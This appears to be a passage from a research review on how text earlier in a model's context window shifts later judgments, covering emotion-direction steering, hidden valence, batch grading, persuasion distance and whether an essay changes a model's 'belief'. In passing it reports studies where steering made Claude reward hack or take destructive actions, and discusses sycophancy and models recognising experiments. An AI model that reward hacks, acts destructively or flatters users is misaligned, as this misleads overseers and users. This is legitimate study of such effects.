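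*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reviews the study and its steering results. Adding the "desperation" direction made Claude more likely to reward hack (satisfy a task's scoring without doing the task), but its text showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also increased reward hacking and produced outbursts in capital letters. Anthropic later applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview, where positive emotion directions increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. An internal valence signal can therefore change what a model does without making its words more positive or negative, and positive valence doesn't always lead to better behaviour.

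Peiris thinks the directions may track situations, such as running out of options under pressure, that people happen to describe in emotional language. Both readings fit most of the results. Peiris also describes a finding that matters more for context-window effects, that the representations are local. They follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to a character, the user or the model, and don't behave like a lasting mood. If so, an essay's tone probably affects a later rating through attention to the essay's text rather than through an emotional state that persists after it.

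In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the mapping, but not the steering, on Google's Gemma 2 27B before any assistant training. The valence axis correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation was already 0.48 in the initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, so the "abstract" representation depends a good deal on the words themselves. At least 52% of the emotion directions were most active on tokens that name no concept, such as punctuation. That could be the same summarising that Tigges and colleagues saw at commas, or an artefact of looking at peak activations. Hollowell proposed a patching test to distinguish these explanations but did not run it.

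### From hidden valence to a later choice

The work above concerns how networks represent tone, or what they write while an experimenter is steering them. Berg and Kaiser's *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) comes closer to a context-window effect because it measured a later choice. A model wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and then had to pick one. While the model processed the passages about one zone, the researchers added a positive or negative valence direction to its internal vectors. They stopped adding it before the model chose.

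In the most careful version, the model wrote all the passages without steering, and the researchers then fed it the same text again with steering applied only to one zone's passages. Every visible word was identical across conditions, so only the KV cache differed. They measured preference as

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and compared it with the value from an unsteered cache. Positive steering raised m and negative steering lowered it, in proportion to the dose. The effect was robust in five of seven models and absent or unreliable in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. In an earlier version, where steering had also changed the passages themselves, the text alone shifted the choice even after the researchers reprocessed it without steering.

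Valence stored at earlier positions can be enough to shift a later choice. The signal also seems to attach to the place described. When the passages described another person's visit, the hidden effect was about the same size, and the model's predictions of what a stranger would choose shifted equally. An essay about Putin could similarly attach positive valence to Putin without the model treating it as its own feeling.

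The effect was nearly absent in the base version of one model, OLMo-2-32B, and appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected replies. Learning to predict ordinary text therefore may not fully explain the effect. But the researchers inserted the signal artificially, and ordinary praise might leave a weaker signal, or one that later positions don't use.

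### Representations that change during a conversation

A direction may also change meaning over a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant promotes chakras and eventually calls itself a god. For questions about chakras, the direction reversed, so that false answers looked "factual", and the model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero. Its representations of basic science questions hardly changed.

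Conversations written by a different model had much the same effect. Science-fiction stories, which the prompt presented as fiction, had far less. When two copies of a model argued in the text about whether they were conscious, the representation swung back and forth with the speaker. The researchers think the network is adapting to the role it is playing, though they have not established the mechanism. They studied truth and ethics, not sentiment, so we don't know whether a favourable essay would shift the sentiment direction in the same way. The network might treat an essay that a user openly assigns as a role or as something closer to a story.

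In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked whether behaviours such as refusing, flattering the user and inventing facts persist from one answer to the next. They added the probability that a behaviour continues to the probability that its absence continues. This sum, which would be 1 if history made no difference, averaged 1.31 and was close to 1.6 for refusal. It tended to be higher for behaviours whose presence and absence the network represented further apart (rank correlation 0.78).

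The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, however, and even a model with no memory would refuse two similar harmful requests in a row. When they shuffled the topics, the internal separation remained but most of the persistence disappeared. When they held the question fixed in one model and varied only what came before it, the sums for the two refusal datasets were about 1.17 and 1.05. Some carryover remains, but much less than in the headline figures, and none of it concerns valence.

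### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to remove the valence signal from the essay and see whether the later rating still moves. The experimenter would measure the gap D between ratings after praise and after criticism, erase the sentiment direction at the essay's positions only, leave the question and answer untouched, and measure D again. The share of the effect that depends on that direction is then

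1 − D_removed / D.

If a gap of 1.5 points shrank to 0.3, the share removed would be 80%. Erasing a random direction should not change D, and erasing the sentiment direction from a neutral essay should not change the rating. The model should also still be able to summarize the essay's argument, since otherwise the experiment has only damaged its memory of the text. The erasure would have to include punctuation. The experiment also needs a model with public weights, which excludes GPT-4o for anyone outside OpenAI.

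Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes the valence signal from earlier text and measures the effect on a later evaluation. Tigges and colleagues removed the signal, but from the same text the model was judging. Berg and Kaiser measured a later choice, but they added a signal instead of removing one.

Removing a valence direction cleanly is also hard. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that erasing one valence axis cut performance by up to 37.2 percentage points (in Qwen3-8B), but notes that this does not isolate the step through which sentiment acts. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested how value directions affect a model's ratings. Erasing a direction gave unreliable results, so the researchers reversed it instead. Reversal would not work here, because it would turn praise into a signal of criticism. A direction fitted in a fresh context might also miss part of the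 signal if the essay has changed how the network represents its subject.

If D stayed large after a successful removal, the cause could be the essay's arguments or the copying of its words. Switching off the entrainment heads in the same model would help distinguish the two.

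## How large the effect is, and when it weakens or reverses

Reported gaps between a model's answers after favourable text and after unfavourable text range from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points. In some experiments, the answers move away from the earlier text. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the earlier text is about and how settled the model's answer already was.

### Assimilation and contrast

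Assimilation is a shift of a judgment toward earlier material, and contrast is a shift away from it. Both terms come from research on how people judge physical stimuli. In 1958 Muzafer Sherif, Daniel Taub and Carl Hovland had people lift a series of small weights and sort them into six categories of heaviness. People judged the weights to be heavier when the experimenters added a reference weight about as heavy as the heaviest in the series, and lighter when the reference weight was far heavier than the rest. Sherif and Hovland extended the idea to attitudes in a 1961 book, arguing that people accept views within a certain distance of their own and reject views beyond it.

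The direction of the effect can also depend on whether the earlier material is part of what is being judged. In 1992 Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless asked German students to think about politicians involved in a scandal. Afterwards the students trusted politicians in general less but trusted specific other politicians more. The disgraced politicians belong to the category "politicians", so thinking of them lowered trust in the category, while other individual politicians looked better by comparison.

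This account predicts assimilation when a model reads an essay praising Putin and then rates Putin, because the essay and the rating are about the same person. Contrast would be more likely if the model rated a different leader after the same essay. The praise-minus-criticism measure is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast.

### Text about the decision at hand

In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) report the largest recent shifts. They gave eight models 24 everyday organisational decisions, each with a more cautious option (such as checking once more or keeping extra stock) and a less cautious one. Before the question, the model read an account of things going badly, an account of things going well, or nothing. Without an account, the models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time on average. That figure fell by 25 percentage points after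 a negative account and rose by 25 after a positive one.

The gap averaged 50 points but ranged from 19 in Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to 82 in Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about half the time in a fresh context and almost never after a bad account. So the newer commercial models were not more resistant than the open ones. Reasoning before answering didn't help either. When the researchers turned on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, the effect of good accounts grew by 24 points. The reasoning they examined described the account as limited evidence but still used it to justify the choice.

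A report of defects and shortages is arguably a reason for some caution, so part of this shift may be a sensible response to weak evidence. But the five open models in the study were also influenced by opinions from Reddit, which added no facts about the decision. Replacing an opinion with an opposing one changed the probability of a choice by 56 percentage points for housing questions, 40 for energy and 28 for working arrangements.

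For preferences between remote and office work, the measured effect depends on the baseline. A neutral passage about the topic raised the preference for remote work by 8 points compared with an empty context. Compared with the neutral passage, neither pro-remote nor pro-office opinions had a clear effect on their own, although the gap between the two sides was still 28 points. Using only an empty context as the baseline would have attributed to the opinions a shift that raising the subject can produce by itself.

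Product reviews separate the two influences better. Zheng and colleagues asked the same five models for the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so every task had one right answer. The reviews discussed only packaging, appearance and other things outside the requirements. The figures are changes in the probability of choosing the wrong product, in percentage points:

| Product reviewed | After praise | After criticism |
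|---|---|---|
| The right one | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| The wrong one | +19.2 | +17.1 |

Criticising the wrong product made models more likely to choose it, by nearly as much as praising it did. On average, which product the review discussed made a difference of 16.9 points, and whether the review was positive or negative made a difference of 2.2. Most of this shift looks like contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to favour whatever the context has already mentioned, because assimilation to the review's tone does not explain it. A study of valence needs to test both praise and criticism of the same thing, because the measured effect of praise alone includes the effect of being mentioned.

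Even text on an unrelated subject can shift a model's judgments. When the context contained accounts of everyday activities, the open models accepted false claims about wind energy 4 to 27 percentage points more often, depending on the claim. Their acceptance of true claims rose much less, though it started at 89% and had little room to rise.

Instructions weaken the effect without removing it. A prompt telling the models to read the accounts critically cut the effect of bad accounts by about 37% but did not reduce the effect of good ones. A reminder to be objective narrowed the gap between opposing Reddit opinions by 15–20%. Moving the text from the user's message into the output of a tool did not change the direction of the shift in four of the five models. In the fifth, Mistral Small 3.2, bad accounts led to less caution instead of more.

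### Emotional stories

In another group of experiments, the model reads upsetting text and then answers questions about itself or does an unrelated task. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), an early example, reports that anxiety-inducing text changed models' answers to a psychiatric questionnaire.

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire. It has 20 items about how a person feels at the moment, such as "I am tense", and total scores run from 20 to 80. They put each item in a separate prompt, either alone or after a roughly 300-word first-person account of a traumatic event. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 without an account, which would mean little or no anxiety in a person, and 67.8 with one, which would mean high anxiety. The averages for the five accounts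 ranged from 61.6 for a car accident to 77.2 for a military trauma.

When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average fell to 44.4, reversing about 63% of the rise. The exercises lowered scores much less after the military story, where the average stayed at 61.6. Neutral text produced lower scores than any story and was less calming than any exercise, so the length of the text alone does not explain the results.

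These shifts are large, but the questionnaire asks about a current state immediately after a first-person story, so a model that predicts how the text would continue could be answering as the narrator. The exercise also always came after the story, so the drop could mean that later text has more influence, or that calm text offsets distressing text wherever it appears.

Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues extended this method in a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) describes how they used standardised prompts to induce seven states, including anger, disgust and sadness, in six models, among them GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models then rated their own states. Wekenborg told *Nautilus* that the results were specific to the prompt, so a sadness prompt raised ratings of sadness but not of disgust or anger. Smaller models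 were usually harder to shift.

The study also included a sentence-completion test, which is closer to a context-window effect because it doesn't ask the model how it feels. After the sadness prompt, the completions contained more negative words. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea points out that the researchers ran this test on only one model. He also considers five runs per condition too few to support some of the more striking percentages. A breathing exercise lowered the emotion ratings, but sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels. Wekenborg accepts that a model might recognise the experiment and answer accordingly.

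In a related experiment, three commercial models did a grocery-shopping task before and after reading traumatic stories. Over 2,250 runs, the stories made the baskets less healthy, with effects of d = 1.07 to 2.05. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers commonly treat 0.8 as large. But repeated runs of one model on one task tend to be similar, which makes the standard deviation small, so even a modest change in the baskets can produce a large d. These values are therefore good evidence that the baskets changed consistently, but weak evidence of how unhealthy they became.

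A gambling experiment found no such effect on average. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a short scene to evoke an emotion without naming it. The scene stayed in the conversation while they played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run because of larger penalties. The other two pay $50 per draw and make money overall.

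The scenes changed the models' ratings of the emotion expressed. Anger, for example, scored as very unpleasant and highly activated. But on average, the induced emotion did not significantly change how the models played. Anger affected play only for some combinations of model and agent software, where it made the model less sensitive to penalties or led it to settle on a few decks too early. Ho and colleagues ran each configuration 18 times, so they could have missed a small effect.

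Feedback may explain part of the difference from the shopping task. The gambling game supplies new wins and losses on every draw, and these soon make up most of the information relevant to the next choice. The shopping task has no comparable feedback that the model could use to correct itself. The gambling study also used small open models, which the Dresden team found harder to influence.

### Judging one item after another

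Companies increasingly use language models to grade items such as search results or code, often many in one conversation. The earlier text then consists of other items and their grades, which the model might use as a standard of comparison.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, found a contrast effect when models scored passages in batches. They asked four models to rate each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. Each batch opened with four or eight passages that human assessors had scored either all 3 or all 0, followed by the same four or eight passages that the assessors had scored 2. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa2-13B generally gave the later passages lower scores when the opening passages were excellent than when they were irrelevant. The researchers call this threshold priming, because the early items seem to set the threshold for the later ones.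 An earlier study by Scholer and colleagues found the same pattern in human assessors.

With four passages in each part, GPT-4 showed the contrast effect for nine of the ten queries and the other models for eight. None showed it for a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, where GPT-4 showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. LLaMa2-70B's results also varied with batch length. It showed contrast with four early and four later passages, no significant difference with four and eight, and slight assimilation with eight and eight. The assimilation result (p = 0.049) could easily be chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made. All four models are now old, so the study is better evidence that contrast can happen than of how common it is today.

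*AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026) tested 12 newer models with 84,088 calls. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on 63 items, deciding whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. They judged each item in a fresh context and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges on other items of the same kind. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

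The direction of the result is unclear. Sid-Ali scores each shift as

BS = P(r\* | history) − P(r\* | fresh context),

where r\* is "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories and "no" after the other two kinds. A positive score after a lopsided history therefore means that the answers moved toward the history's majority verdict. The average after mostly-"no" histories was −0.113, which under this formula means fewer "no" answers. Sid-Ali nevertheless reads it as more "no" answers. The two readings imply opposite changes in the share of "yes" answers:

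| Earlier verdicts | Average score | Change in "yes" by the formula | Change in "yes" by Sid-Ali's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11 points | −11 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5 points | +5 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10 points | −10 points |

On Sid-Ali's reading, "yes" is about 17 points more common after mostly-"yes" histories than after mostly-"no" ones, which is assimilation. The formula instead gives a contrast effect, with "yes" about 6 points less common after mostly-"yes" histories.

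Several other results in the paper fit the formula better. Sid-Ali measured the probability of "yes" directly in two small models judging code. In a fresh context, the probabilities were 0.13 and 0.14, and they rose after both mostly positive and mostly negative histories. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments all ten times in a fresh context, but accepted all five every time after ten mostly negative exchanges. Some scores for the two small models on code were as low as −0.39, but "no" was already by far the likelier answer, so its probability had little room to rise by 39 points.

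The project's code repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, summarises an earlier version of the results as assimilation throughout, but the final paper describes assimilation when the history agrees with the item's correct verdict and contrast when it doesn't. Sid-Ali has released the responses, so someone could settle the question by recomputing the scores. Until then, the direction of the effect is best treated as unsettled.

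The most common verdict differed from the fresh-context verdict, in either direction, in 15.3% of combinations of model, item and history (29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals). Some of these flips are due to chance, because a model evenly divided on an item can give different majorities in two sets of ten runs. But in about 88% of the cases with enough usable answers, all the fresh-context verdicts agreed, so chance can't account for most of the flips.

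### Uncertainty, length and position

Items on which a model wavered in a fresh context moved more. Sid-Ali measured wavering by entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of "yes" answers in the fresh context. H is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average score was 0.041 away from zero for items with H = 0 and 0.135 away for items with H above 0.72, about three times as far.

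Context can shift uncertain items by more percentage points than confident ones even when it changes the log-odds of both equally. If a history adds one unit to the log-odds of "yes" for every item, an item at 50% rises 23 points to 73%, while an item at 95% rises only 3 points to 98%. Sid-Ali also reports a rank correlation of 0.47 between entropy and the absolute size of the shift, but random variation alone would produce some correlation. Two sets of ten runs on an evenly divided item will usually differ somewhat even if the history has no effect.

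People can misjudge which items a model is uncertain about. Of the cases Sid-Ali had labelled ambiguous in advance, 79% got the same answer in every fresh-context run. Someone who wants to protect borderline cases should therefore identify them by running the model several times or reading its probabilities, rather than by their own judgment.

Scores were about the same on average after 50 exchanges as after 5, and the rank correlation between history length and score was −0.001. If each additional exchange gave a model more evidence about the kind of judge it was supposed to be, the shift should have grown, unless it had already levelled off within five exchanges, the shortest history Sid-Ali tested. Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. Going from 5 to 50 exchanges raised its probability of "yes" by another 4 points after mostly-"no" histories and 13 points after mostly-"yes" ones.

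Sid-Ali also concludes that position makes no difference. In two small models judging code, five negative exchanges within a history of 50 gave scores of −0.36 at the start, −0.39 at the end and −0.38 when spread out. The other 45 exchanges were evenly split between "yes" and "no". But 50 evenly split exchanges with no negative block gave −0.30 in one model and −0.45 in the other, an average of about −0.38. The five negative exchanges may therefore have had no effect in any position, so we can't tell from this experiment whether position matters. The recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3's few-shot answers is better evidence that position sometimes matters.

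Replacing the evaluations with factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, made the shift much smaller. After 50 factual exchanges, the score was −0.05 in GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.18 in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with −0.30 and −0.45 after 50 evenly split evaluations. Most of the shift therefore came from the earlier exchanges being evaluations, and a smaller part from the length of the history. Whether those evaluations were favourable seems to have mattered less, since the scores across all 12 models were almost the same after mostly-"no" and evenly split histories.

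The evenly split history is therefore a better baseline than an empty context for measuring the effect of valence, as the neutral Reddit passages were. Judging each item in a fresh context is still better for getting a verdict without carryover, as Sid-Ali recommends.

### Distance from the model's own view

A favourable essay may be close to or far from what the model would have answered without it. Wang and Koch (2026) varied this distance in *Beyond Sycophancy*, using an experiment modelled on Sherif and Hovland's work. They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one option (1) to a strong preference for the other (7). They then asked again, reminding the model of its most likely answer and adding a persuasive argument for a position one to six points away.

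The model's average rating moved 30–50% of the way from its original answer to the position the argument supported when the two were one or two points apart, but 7–24% of the way when they were four or more points apart. This drop was significant in five of the eight models.

Models can close a smaller share of a larger gap and still move just as far. Closing 40% of a two-point gap and closing 16% of a five-point gap are both moves of 0.8 points. The reported ranges are compatible with a typical move of somewhat under a point whatever the size of the gap, so a model could produce the whole pattern by moving slightly toward every argument.

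The probabilities of individual ratings are better evidence of a limit. When an argument supported a rating two points from Qwen-3.7-Max's original answer, that rating gained 80% as much probability as the original answer lost. The figure was 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At four points or more, the original answer still lost probability, but in most models the supported rating gained very little. These models mainly became less sure or moved part of the way. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, accepting positions most readily when they were four points away.

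Wang and Koch estimated that acceptance began to level off between about 2.3 and 3.6 points in the older or smaller models and between about 4.0 and 4.6 in the newer ones. The newer models therefore accepted a wider range of positions, but resisted more sharply outside it. On average, every model's ratings still drifted toward even the distant positions. Assimilation weakened, but no model showed the reversal that Sherif's subjects showed with very heavy reference weights.

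Argument quality is unlikely to explain the effect of distance, though distant arguments might have been worse because it is hard to make a good case for an extreme position. The researchers had a model rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit, without giving it their distances. Controlling for these ratings, length and emotional tone changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3–19%.

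These results don't isolate the effect of tone. The prompts included reasons for a specific position and a reminder of the model's earlier answer, and moving toward a new argument can be reasonable. The 30–50% figure therefore isn't an estimate of what praise alone would do. An essay praising a politician also doesn't usually recommend a rating, so its distance from the model's own view is unclear. The 1.5-point difference in the Putin ratings compares two essays with each other, so it can't be converted into a share of a gap closed.

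The pattern did not appear with factual questions. Wang and Koch repeated the experiment with four models and 17 factual items whose correct answers lay at one end of the scale. They kept only items on which the models already gave the correct side a probability of at least 70%. Three models showed no reliable relation between distance and acceptance, and Qwen-3.7-Max never raised the probability it gave to the positions that the arguments supported.

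Confidence alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put 98% of its probability on a single rating when it first judged the moral dilemmas, yet nearby arguments still shifted its ratings. A model can give the same opinion every time in a fresh context and still change it readily when the context contains an argument for a different one.

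## Why the effect confounds claims that a model changed its mind

In the first of their two studies, Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 essays praising Putin and 50 criticising him. Its overall evaluation of him was 2.07 standard deviations higher after praise than after criticism. A gap like this would appear if the model had changed its mind, but also if the tone of the essay had only carried over into the evaluation.

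### Six explanations for one gap

Carried-over tone, in Lehr and colleagues' strict sense, moves the rating toward the valence of the earlier text, whatever else that text contains. Persuasion by content moves the rating because the model uses the essay's arguments and facts, whether good or bad. Sycophancy would produce the same gap if GPT-4o took the request for a favourable essay as a sign that the user likes Putin. Lehr and colleagues asked for the model's "true perceptions" partly because they foresaw this. In role-play, the model keeps answering as the essay's author because nothing has clearly ended the assignment.

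A fifth possibility is commitment to one's own words, which psychologists explain in several ways. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when they act against their attitudes, so they change the attitude to fit the act. Elliot Aronson thought the conflict was between the act and the person's self-image. Daryl Bem thought people work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour, which requires no conflict. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) turned each theory into a decision rule for simulated people run by a language model. A simulated person with none of the three rules showed no attitude change in any condition, so having acted is not always enough to shift a model's answers.

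The last candidate is belief-like updating, a change that responds to evidence, extends to related questions and guides action. It overlaps with persuasion, which bad arguments can also produce, but in belief-like updating they should change the answer less than good arguments do.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the gap between ratings after praise and after criticism, if an experimenter changes only one thing.

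| Explanation | Only the tone differs, same facts | Same words, another author | Order instead of choice | Weaker evidence, same tone | User seems to want the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried-over tone | Gap remains | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Persuasion by content | Disappears | Same | Same | Smaller if the arguments seem less convincing | Same |
| Commitment to own words | Remains if the tone amounts to taking a side | Disappears | Smaller | Same | Same |
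| Sycophancy | Disappears | Same if the user's wish is equally clear | Same if the user's wish is equally clear | Same | Reverses |
| Role-play | Remains if the tone is part of the role | Smaller | Same or larger | Same | Same while the role lasts |
| Belief-like updating | Disappears | Same, or larger if the author may know more | Same | Smaller, in proportion to the evidence | Same |

These predictions are for pure cases. The first row holds only for the strict version of the hypothesis, because the admirer-and-critic calculation predicts a larger gap after chosen essays than after ordered ones.

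A model may also give the expected result because it recognises the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with Asch's conformity study, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the real participant speaks. When the prompt described a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, never followed the group. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model followed the group in 83% of trials, and it stated the correct answer before overriding it. On an unfamiliar task with the same structure, it followed the group in 39% of trials. Naming the experiment hardly changed the behaviour of two Llama models.

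Bose notes that naming cognitive dissonance may work as an instruction to conform. The Putin prompts never mention cognitive dissonance, but they follow a standard script from that literature. Bose did not test whether a familiar script is enough without the name.

### Why two conditions are not enough

The measured gap D can be written as a sum:

D = T + A + C + S + R + B + I

A study that compares a model's evaluations after praise with those after criticism measures only the total difference between them. Tone, arguments, commitment, sycophancy, role-play and belief-like updating can all contribute to that difference, and they can strengthen or weaken one another's effects. The study can't determine how much is due to each. Running more conversations makes the estimate of the total more precise but doesn't separate the contributions.

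Take two imaginary models that both show the gap of 2.07. In model A all of it comes from tone. In model B tone contributes 0.60, arguments 0.77 and the user's apparent wish 0.70. Now add a condition in which the user supplies the favourable essay but seems to dislike Putin, or supplies the critical essay but seems to like him:

| | Gap when the user seems to agree with the essay | Gap when the user seems to disagree |
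|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Model B | 2.07 | 0.67 |

S, half the difference between the two columns, is zero for model A and 0.70 for model B. The remaining 1.37 in model B still mixes the effects of tone and arguments, and separating them would take another condition. Varying all five things in the earlier table, with two versions of each, takes 2⁵ = 32 conditions, or 4,800 conversations at the 150 per condition that Lehr and colleagues used in their second study.

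Even a well-chosen extra condition measures the combined effect of everything it changes. In that second study, the gap was 2.32 standard deviations when GPT-4o could nominally choose its essay and 1.76 when the prompt ordered one, so about three quarters of the gap appeared without a choice. The other 0.56 is an interaction between choice and valence. We would expect this interaction if the model became committed to the essay it chose, but also if it made inferences about the writer. The two prompts also differ in wording and in how forcefully they state the user's wish.

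The terms in the sum may not correspond to separate mechanisms, either. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) searched for the weights behind sycophancy in two small open models, using only cases in which a model had given in to a user's unsupported suggestion or doubt. They then set 1,000 weights in each model to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept nearly all their general ability, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and software tools, including correct ones. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. That overlap is substantial but far from complete, since repeating the original search on fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%. S and B can still be measured separately by changing the prompt, but training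 a model to reduce S may also reduce B.

### Can the context window be a rival explanation?

Cummins and colleagues object that the context window is "a fact, not a rival hypothesis" because it is part of the machinery, while an analogue of selfhood is a proposed explanation of why the machinery gives this particular result. A chess program's queen move can likewise be explained at two levels, by the voltages in its processor or by the opponent's exposed king. Both explanations can be true, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

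This exposes a weakness in the original argument, which concluded by elimination that something humanlike must have contributed to the shift. It reasoned that the shift depended on choice, and that context-window effects supposedly cannot depend on choice. But the offer of a choice is itself text in the context window. Cummins and colleagues add that trivial changes in formatting or wording can alter a model's output dramatically, and that none of these effects requires a self, so the effect of choice could be another effect of this kind.

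The objection does not show that the shift involves no cognition. Every human judgment passes through neurons, and psychologists still run experiments to find out whether a judgment followed the evidence or the wish to please. What the dispute needs is a hypothesis at the same level as its competitors. Let x be the question, y the answer, v the valence of the earlier text, and w everything else about that text, including who wrote it and why. The restated hypothesis is

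p(y | x, v, w) = p(y | x, v).

The hypothesis is that only the valence of the earlier text affects later ratings. A single reliable difference between ratings after two equally positive texts would refute it. The texts could differ in whether the model chose to write them or was ordered to, or in whether the model or the user wrote them, which is what Cummins and colleagues varied in their experiments.

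The choice result counts against this strict hypothesis if the chosen and ordered essays were equally positive. Lehr and colleagues checked this by having Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and adjusting for its ratings barely changed the effect. But refuting the strict hypothesis does not establish an analogue of selfhood, because inference about the writer, sensitivity to wording and the other explanations in the table remain possible.

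### "Just next-token prediction"

Being trained to predict text does not rule out a model having something like a belief. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, compare dismissing models as text predictors to calling humans "just next-child producers" because evolution selected them for reproduction. A simple objective can produce a complicated system. Humans wrote most of the training text with goals of their own, so a network that models those goals may predict the text better. Most current models have also gone through post-training, so they have learned more than next-token prediction.

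Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the same point about truth. A network trained for some other goal may still track what is true as a means to that goal. Neither paper shows that models have beliefs, and Hussain and colleagues say explicitly that they don't argue for that claim.

Any belief-like process in a language model would have to act by changing the model's next-token probabilities. "The rating rose because the model predicts positive text after positive text" and "the rating rose because the model came to evaluate Putin more favourably" can therefore both be true, unless the first means that only valence matters. In Harvard's article, Lehr says that carried-over positivity doesn't explain why the shift was larger under choice. The valence-only explanation fails there, but next-token prediction in general could produce both the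 shift and its larger size under choice.

The positions are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human cognitive dissonance. They add that their results do not indicate sentience. The claim of mimicry is about the pattern of answers, which a model could learn from text written by people.

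### What researchers require of a belief

Researchers use widely different standards for what counts as a belief. Every context-window effect is a belief shift under the definition that Geng and colleagues use. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a standard close to one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. GPT-4o with an essay in its context window might well meet that standard.

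*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a system can represent the world without believing anything, because beliefs differ from other representations in the standard of correctness that applies to them. Someone who believes it is raining on a dry day is mistaken, but someone who only imagines rain is not. Rating experiments cannot settle whether that standard applies to a network's internal states.

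Herrmann and Levinstein offer requirements that are easier to test. They look for a representation inside the network that is accurate on settled questions, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces its answers. An experimenter can test for use by altering the representation and seeing whether the answers get worse. Coherence is a demanding test in practice. In earlier work, they examined a method that had told true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy using a network's internal state. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The accuracy requirement rules out contested questions, so asking whether Putin is a good leader is a poor way to look for a model's beliefs.

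These requirements concern belief at one moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how belief should change. The standard Bayesian answer is P₁(H) = P₀(H | E), meaning that confidence in H after learning E should equal the earlier confidence in H given E. Suppose H is the claim that Putin is a good leader, and E is the fact that a model wrote praise of him when asked to. E is about equally likely whether H is true or false, so P₁(H) should be almost the same as P₀(H). Lehr and colleagues agree that it is irrational for a model to shift its view after writing such an essay, and they claim that people are irrational in the same way.

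Writing an essay may plausibly bring up facts that a quick answer would have missed, much as step-by-step reasoning does. But the facts in a one-sided essay are selected to support that side, and a careful reasoner would take that into account.

### Which requirements an experiment can test

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned coherence into a behavioural test. They asked each model for 16 different outputs about the same case, such as the probability that a patient has kidney disease, whether to order a test, and whether to take a bet at given odds. They then assumed that a single hidden number z, the degree of belief, lies behind all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision,

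logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(z) is the log-odds, ln(z/(1 − z)). If the assumption is right, z estimated from some of the answers should predict the others. With 500 cases in each of three subjects, the predictions for the most capable models ranked outcomes correctly about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse.

Smolin and Wilder also distinguish the beliefs of a model (a set of weights) from those of an instance (the weights plus the text in one context window). They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked the models repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. Roughly half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning was in the context window. The weights stay the same after an essay, so any change of mind belongs to the instance.

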